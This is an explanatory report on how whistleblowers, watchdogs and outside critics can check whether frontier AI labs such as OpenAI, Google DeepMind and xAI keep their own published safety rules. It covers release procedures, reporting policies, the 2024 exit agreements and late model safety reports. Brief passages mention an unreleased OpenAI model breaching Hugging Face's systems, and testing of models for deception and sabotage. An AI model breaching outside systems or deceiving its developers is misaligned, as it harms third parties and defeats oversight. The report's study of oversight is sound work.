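# Whistleblowing and Outside Allegations as an Early Check on Frontier AI Labs' Compliance with Their Own Safety Rules

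## How a frontier lab clears a model for release, and who can object

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Many publish a safety framework, a set of rules for what protections the company must have in place if a model has dangerous capabilities. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the framework might require that it reliably refuse to do so before customers can use it. Companies write these rules themselves and, for the most part, also judge whether they have followed them.

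Some who dispute that judgement are whistleblowers, current or former workers who report suspected wrongdoing or danger inside the company, to an authority or to the public. Others belong to watchdog groups, which have no inside access and work from what the lab publishes. Whether either can detect a broken rule before the lab releases a model depends a good deal on how the lab turns a trained model into a product and who sees what during that process.

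### What a safety framework contains

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria and observed that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies to account. The frameworks differ, but their structure is fairly standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, sets out tiers of risk, the protections a lab needs at each tier, and a procedure for deciding whether development, release or use may go ahead.

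OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). In each, OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent.

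Cybersecurity shows how the thresholds work. A model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have three protections:

- security controls for the model itself
- safeguards against misuse, before anyone outside the company gets access
- misalignment safeguards, meaning protections against a model that deceives or acts against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment" (a watchdog group and OpenAI later disputed the wording here).

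A model counts as Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Anyone with access can check whether a required report exists. It is much harder to show that safeguards failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the general test for release, because OpenAI's own advisers decide what is sufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

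A lab can also change its rules. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical. Anyone alleging a breach therefore has to say which version of the rules applied on which date.

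Anyone who alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety rules also has to say which document it violated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a large developer's published framework legally binding on it (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose. This document is separate from the Preparedness Framework but refers to it for detail on how the company decides on releases.

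### The steps to release

METR's template would have a lab start assessing risk when the main training run begins, then run lighter tests at set points, such as each doubling of effective computing power or before new teams get access. Under its looser framework, OpenAI tests a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development.

Events in 2026 pushed OpenAI to start earlier. That summer, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI widened the monitoring and paused some training. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, by late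 September OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could continue.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated capability tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, on every model its framework covers. Staff test a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If they are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or expert testers.

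A score above the threshold does not decide the final finding, which is a judgement on all the evidence. Accounts differ on how OpenAI organises this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and the company's reply that the team still exists.

**Internal deployment** is the lab's own use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. For instance, engineers may write code with it, or researchers may have it run experiments. A capable model with access to company systems can do damage at this stage. OpenAI's framework already covers an AI agent used only internally if it is a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own alignment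 testing and close monitoring.

**Outside testing.** An independent evaluator is an outside body that a lab allows to test its models or review its safety work. OpenAI has supported such tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. The company said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, which compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

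Under its framework, OpenAI commits to third-party testing only if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". Outside testing also doesn't always come before internal use. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether external safety tests had finished before broad internal deployment, the answers included before, after and partly before.

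An evaluator with access to a model can measure its capabilities. To judge whether the lab has kept its rules, the evaluator would also need to know which safeguards the lab has in place and how it has classified the model. At OpenAI, that information is in reports written for the company's own advisers.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reads the Capabilities Report and, if a model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group cannot block a release by withholding its advice, because under the framework it has no ability to "filibuster" and leadership can decide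 without it.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and can accept whatever risk remains. The procedure therefore allows them to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Doing so could still break the separate rule that a High model needs sufficient safeguards, but an objector would have to argue that the safeguards were insufficient. After OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

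The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, but the power to reverse them rests with the board itself. The framework does not require either body to approve a release, so to stop one, the directors must learn of a problem in time and choose to step in.

A system card is the safety report a lab publishes with a model, usually on release day. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish three things for major deployments: the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model above the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

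The table shows what four groups can normally see at OpenAI. "Safety staff" are the people who run the tests, build the safeguards or advise on them. Other employees are explicitly entitled only to a summary, on request, of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Most of the remaining entries are inferred from who does the work.

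| Step | Safety staff | Other staff | Independent evaluators | Outsiders with published documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Early tests and monitoring alerts | Their own part of the work | Checkpoints, if the lab supplies them | Nothing, unless the lab makes an announcement |
| Capability tests | Full results | A summary on request | Results of their own tests | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Records of the model's behaviour in use | The model, if they have access | Varies by lab | Nothing |
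| Outside testing | The evaluators' findings | Whatever the summary includes | The versions and information the lab supplies | Nothing |
| Safety Advisory Group | The recommendation, if they work on it | A summary on request | Nothing, unless the group asks for their opinion | Nothing |
| Leadership decision | The outcome | The outcome | Nothing by right | Nothing until launch |
| Board committee | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | Nothing |
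| System card | Drafts and final text | Final text | Final text, to compare with their own findings | Their first account of tests and safeguards |
| Public release | The product, and data on its use | The product | The product | The product |

### Why a watchdog usually starts on release day

Suppose a watchdog group suspects that OpenAI has used a model with High cybersecurity capability without the required misalignment safeguards. To make the case, the group needs to know the rule, the level OpenAI assigned to the model, the safeguards in place, and whether the company used the model internally on a large scale. The rule is in OpenAI's framework, which is already public. The level and the safeguards normally appear in the system card, and OpenAI says in its governance framework that it publishes these details "when a model launches". OpenAI may not disclose the extent of internal use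 at all. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter, but these go to California's Office of Emergency Services.

So the group can start reading the card at about the time customers start using the model. That is too late for a rule about internal deployment, because the conduct in question took place before launch. If the card does not mention a safeguard, an outsider often cannot tell, until the lab replies, whether the lab skipped the safeguard or only left it out of the card.

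One exception is OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which appeared on 7 August, before Astra's release, and disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the model. This gave outsiders the most important fact about the model's classification early enough to ask what the Critical rules required before it was released. But OpenAI chose what to disclose and when, and a lab that is quietly breaking a rule has little reason to volunteer such information.

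### What an early check requires

A compliance allegation is a claim that a lab has broken a specific rule, either its own or a legal one. An example is "The lab rated this model High for cybersecurity and released it without the misuse safeguards its framework requires," which someone with the right documents can test. "This model will help criminals" is a general warning. A lab might follow every rule and still release something dangerous because the rules are weak, or break a rule without anyone coming to harm. Employees often raise a warning and an allegation together, which makes it easy for a lab to answer the warning and ignore the allegation.

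For an allegation to work as an early check, four conditions have to hold:

1. Someone knows of the breach. This takes knowledge of the rule as well as the facts, and an engineer who sees a missing safeguard may not realise that the framework requires it.
2. That person knows before public release. Safety staff often will, and evaluators may if the lab shows them enough. Outsiders usually will not.
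3. They can reach a person with the power to stop the release. At OpenAI that means the chief executive, the chief executive's designee or the board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review the decision. Any employee can report a suspected violation under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate such reports, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so before launch.
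4. The person with that power acts, by delaying the release or by putting the missing safeguard in place first. An inquiry that opens after launch, or a promise to clarify the rule next time, may improve later releases but does not meet this condition.

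## OpenAI in 2024: exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and reporting policies

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned as pay. People who knew how the company tested its models therefore had a strong financial reason to keep quiet after they left.

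### The exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. She reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Bullock and Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI point out that the ban also covered criticism based on public facts. An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects a company's secrets, but this one would also have stopped a former safety researcher from saying that a published safety report left out a promised test, even though any reader could have checked this.

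Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's story. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treated the signatures as a sign that he did know. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

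OpenAI withdrew the threat to equity, dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard departure process and said it would release former employees from the agreements they had signed. It kept its confidentiality agreements. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reports that Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

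In a second complaint in July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators. They also said the company had made staff waive their right to government rewards for useful tips, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. That reply did not settle whether the earlier contracts had broken the law.

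### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

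The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about what their models could do and how well their protections worked. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company itself.

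The signatories argued that existing law did not solve this, because ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. If OpenAI had skipped a test in 2024 that it had promised in its Preparedness Framework, it would not necessarily have broken the law, so an employee who reported it might not have been protected. California's SB 53 has since narrowed that gap by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

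The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
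4. Companies would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee may wrongly believe that the internal process has failed, and a leaked document can't be taken back. The signatories addressed part of this objection by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first and avoid releasing more than necessary. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. It has largely moved to the signatories' position on the first principle but not on the fourth.

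The letter was a general warning rather than a compliance allegation, since it did not identify a model or a broken rule. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described it as part of a familiar cycle at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, its members speak out, and the company then dissolves the team and says the work is everyone's responsibility. OpenAI had dissolved one of its best-known safety teams the month before.

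### Three disputes over OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. On the day the Right to Warn letter appeared, Kokotajlo claimed in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing that used the unreleased GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without first getting the board's approval.

Microsoft initially told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models. After the article came out, it acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. OpenAI's own statement defended its safety record in general terms. Kokotajlo said the board found out only after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. The public learned of the claim in June 2024, almost 15 months after GPT-4's general release, when it was too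 late to stop the tests. This is the strongest of the three compliance allegations because it concerned a definite approval step and Microsoft, which skipped that step, eventually confirmed the main fact.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He sent it to board members after a security incident. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

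Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. In a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had accused him of leaking a document about safety planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had told him that it fired him, rather than warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of its security.

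His memo was not about a particular release, so it cannot be placed before or after one. It reached people with power over the chief executive, which few internal complaints do, but there is no public record of what they did with it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) describes a similar dispute in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

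**Safety tests for GPT-4o.** OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On 12 July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's main safety tests into one week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the testing period as "less than a week".

OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The team member added that this was not the best way to do it and that the company was rethinking its approach.

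OpenAI's framework set no minimum time for testing, so finishing in a week was not a breach by itself. To show a breach, a critic would have needed to identify a required test that staff skipped or ran too poorly to count. Outsiders had little evidence for this because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's system card until 8 August, almost three months after the release. The staff who ran the tests knew about the time pressure before launch, but the public did not hear of it until two months afterwards.

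### OpenAI's reporting policy today

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, an anonymous 24-hour reporting service, in April 2024, shortly before these disputes became public. That October it became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, a three-page document mostly about misconduct. In January 2026 it replaced this with a 13-page version that explicitly allows staff to report noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

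A report about a broken safety rule could be handled in either of two ways under the new policy. If an engineer says colleagues *intentionally* violated a safety policy, OpenAI treats this as possible misconduct. Investigators then gather documents, interview people and try to determine whether someone broke a rule. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

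If the engineer says only that a model lacks a safeguard the framework requires, OpenAI treats the report as an AI safety concern. It encourages staff to raise such concerns first in ordinary meetings about research and launches, but they can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may conclude that the right people have already made the decision with enough information.

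OpenAI states that this second process is not a formal investigation. Its aim is to check that decision makers are properly informed, which helps if they have overlooked a problem but is less useful if they know about it and have decided to release the model anyway. The policy also doesn't require OpenAI to hold a release while Compliance looks into a concern. Even the 30-day update for misconduct could come too late, because OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's main safety tests into about a week.

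Staff can report to government authorities without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting failures to comply with SB 53. Taking the same information to a journalist or an independent evaluator is much riskier, because OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The policy notes that the law in the European Union may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public.

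The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, had reviewed the 2024 version and discussed its criticisms with OpenAI. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab, but found no way for staff to appeal an outcome and little evidence that Compliance is independent of management. It also warned that an internal promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. AIWI found that the text omitted several practices that California law requires, though OpenAI might follow them anyway.

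### How the other labs compare

Most of what outsiders know about the other labs' policies comes from the labs' own questionnaire answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which does not list Meta. The table combines those answers with OpenAI's current policy and AIWI's January 2026 account of which policies were public.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Who is covered | What staff can report | Anonymous reports | Who investigates |
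|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, revised in January 2026 | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers; former employees in the EU | Misconduct and AI safety concerns, including breaches of its framework | Yes, with technical protection | Compliance and subject experts for safety concerns; one of several investigation teams for misconduct |
| Anthropic | In part: it has published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower | Legal and framework breaches, other safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, misleading statements | Yes, with technical protection | An internal function that can investigate senior managers |
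| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | The same groups as Anthropic | The same subjects as Anthropic | Yes, with technical protection | An internal function that can investigate senior managers |
| xAI | No | Not disclosed | Legal violations | Yes, but no technical measures specified | An internal function that can investigate senior managers |
| Meta | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

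Google DeepMind described its policy as public because Google publishes a code of conduct. AIWI did not count this because the detailed policies are available only to employees. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether those policies match what the company told the Future of Life Institute.

xAI gave the narrowest answer, listing only violations of laws and regulations. In 2025, an employee who saw xAI break its own safety framework might not have been able to report it under the policy, though SB 53 may have changed that.

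All four companies that answered said their investigators could open a case involving senior management without approval and could bring in outside experts. These powers matter when the executive who approved the release is accused of breaking a rule, but they don't necessarily let investigators stop the executive's decision.

The survey answers should also be read with care because the options were broad. One question mentioned regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, and OpenAI chose the option for full protection of outside disclosures. But it added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws, which is a smaller group. OpenAI also reported having no deadlines in 2025, before its new policy added deadlines for misconduct.

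For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company survey answers collected up to 3 June 2026. Five companies returned the survey, including Meta but not xAI. Of the four indicators under "governance and accountability", one covers company structure and three cover whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who speak up.

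In that category, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The published grades are averages of expert opinion and do not separate whistleblowing from company structure. The Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### What staff think of these channels

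Even a good reporting policy will not help uncover violations of safety rules if employees are unaware of the policy or afraid to use it. There is much less evidence on whether employees know about these policies and feel safe using them than on what the policies contain.

AIWI has designed an anonymous survey for staff at six companies: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, which channels they would use and how their employer evaluates reports. Coventry University's ethics board approved the design. AIWI promises a report but has not announced a sample size or any results on the survey's website, so the survey cannot yet show whether staff trust these channels.

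The survey is voluntary and respondents need not name their employer, so the results may not represent all staff or allow comparisons between labs, though AIWI does not intend to rank companies. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false responses. A cautious employee might want an explanation before taking part.

AIWI reported in *Call on AI companies* (2025) that many current and former insiders it had interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, and it was campaigning at the time for companies to publish their policies, so these comments show that the problem exists but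 not how common it is.

AIWI has also collected six named and 16 anonymous cases of people at AI and large technology companies who raised concerns. In most of the cases it has studied, people tried internal channels before going outside. Similarly, about three-quarters of people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first raised the matter at work. But both groups leave out most successful internal reports, because people whose employers fix the problem have little reason to contact a regulator or a journalist.

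Nobody outside the companies can fill in those missing cases. In 2025 AIWI found that none of the major AI companies published figures on how well their reporting systems worked, such as the outcomes of reports. A lab could have stopped several releases because of internal reports, or none, and its published policy would look the same. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a legal letter demanding that it stop a campaign about internal whistleblowing channels.

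Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom leads AIWI, argue that such cases discourage other employees from objecting, whatever the true reason for the dismissal, because they see someone object and then lose her job, and cannot find out whether the two were connected.

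## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: releases without the promised safety reports

Outside critics can check whether a lab has published the documents it promised, even though they cannot see what its staff see. In 2025, critics accused Google and xAI of releasing their flagship models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, without safety reports.

### What the two companies had promised

In July 2023 Google and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records their promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Only models more powerful overall than any already released were in scope. Each report would cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which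 testers try to make a model misbehave. xAI was not among the seven companies listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

Both Google and xAI did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to:

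- assess a model's risks before deploying it
- be open with the public about how they did this
- explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

They also affirmed an existing practice of publicly reporting what their models could do and where people should not use them.

Neither set of commitments included a deadline for publishing a model's report, so a company could publish late and still claim to have kept its word. The Seoul signatories could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

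### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it an "experimental version" but also said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That claim made it hard for Google to argue that the model was too weak to fall under the White House commitments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the report a week later, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the apparent breach in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had also not answered their questions about whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model.

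The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

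On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. TIME reported that Google had found significant, but not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking. The public had been able to use the model for 34 days before these results were available. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

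### Whether an "experimental" release counts

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google used such releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that the company would publish a card at the model's production launch.

This argument has some merit. A model can change a good deal between a trial and the final version, and few people would call it a public release if a lab let several hundred testers try an unfinished model. But days before Doshi's interview, Google had opened this trial to all users of its free Gemini app, a group TIME put at hundreds of millions of people.

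The White House commitments also support the critics' view, because they refer to "public releases" and make no exception for trials. The Seoul text is less clear, because its signatories promised to assess risks before "deploying" a model but did not define the word.

Google decides which releases to call experimental, and therefore when it owes a report. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one due after the 2.5 series became generally available. A model that never becomes generally available may not get even a model card. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

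### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, about 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, had emailed politicians asking them to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

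They argued that once anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each release which governments and outside groups had tested the model and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. But it also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to launch. Google also named three private testers, including Apollo Research, whose names it had left out of its April document, so the letter and TIME's questions at least brought out new information.

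Giving the British institute late access did not clearly break the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the "home government" Google was supposed to keep informed was that of the United States. The stronger argument against Google is that it had promised to explain how outsiders took part and then did not answer when reporters asked. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google could argue that its answer in August was enough.

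No official body settled the dispute. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked the UK government to assess whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories to "stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework, but she did not say whether it had complied (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

### Grok 4 and the missing framework

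xAI was already late with a different document. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes as largely placeholders. The company then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, pointed this out within days, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The full framework carries the date 20 August, more than three months after the deadline.

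In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, unveiled the model in a livestream on 9 July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI claimed to have evaluated it internally but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. Without a final framework, outsiders could not say which limits Grok 4 should have met, which made it harder to allege anything beyond the missing model card.

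xAI did eventually publish a card for Grok 4, probably on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The date is uncertain because TIME reported on 29 August that the company had yet to release any safety report for the model. The card was certainly out by 17 November, when xAI referred to it in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

### Criticism from rival labs

Two of the most prominent critics worked for xAI's competitors. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing" and called this "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek all publish such documentation. He also warned that Grok's "companion mode" would worsen emotional dependence on chatbots.

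The warning about companion mode was a general product warning. The complaint about the card was closer to a compliance allegation, but both researchers appealed mainly to other labs' customary practice, which does not bind xAI. A stricter allegation would have cited the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed.

Barak said he had been reluctant to comment "since I work at a competitor", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. A rival's employee has an interest in making xAI look careless and may be less critical of lapses at OpenAI. That year, OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's, and published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

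The conflict of interest matters little here, because anyone could check whether xAI had published a card. It would matter much more if Marks or Barak had claimed that Grok 4 was dangerous based on tests that only they had seen. Researchers at rival labs also have some advantages as critics, because they know how much testing a lab can reasonably finish before a launch and xAI cannot fire them. But they have no more access than other outsiders to what xAI tested.

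### How much a missing report proves

A missing document is the easiest breach for an outsider to prove, because they only need to compare the lab's promise with its website. Google disputed what it had promised and when the promise applied, but never that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was missing. But a report due at launch cannot be late before launch, so in both cases critics could object only after customers had the model.

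A missing report is also weak evidence about whether a model is safe. Bankston offered two explanations for Google's thin first model card. Google might have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its safety tests, or finished them and decided to withhold the results until a wider launch. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, though the first would have been a serious safety failure and the second only a failure of openness.

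Google's later results suggest that the delay did not conceal a dangerous model. According to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not cross its thresholds for autonomy or for "uplift", meaning help to people trying to cause harm. Google was judging its own model, and nobody could have predicted the result from the model card's absence.

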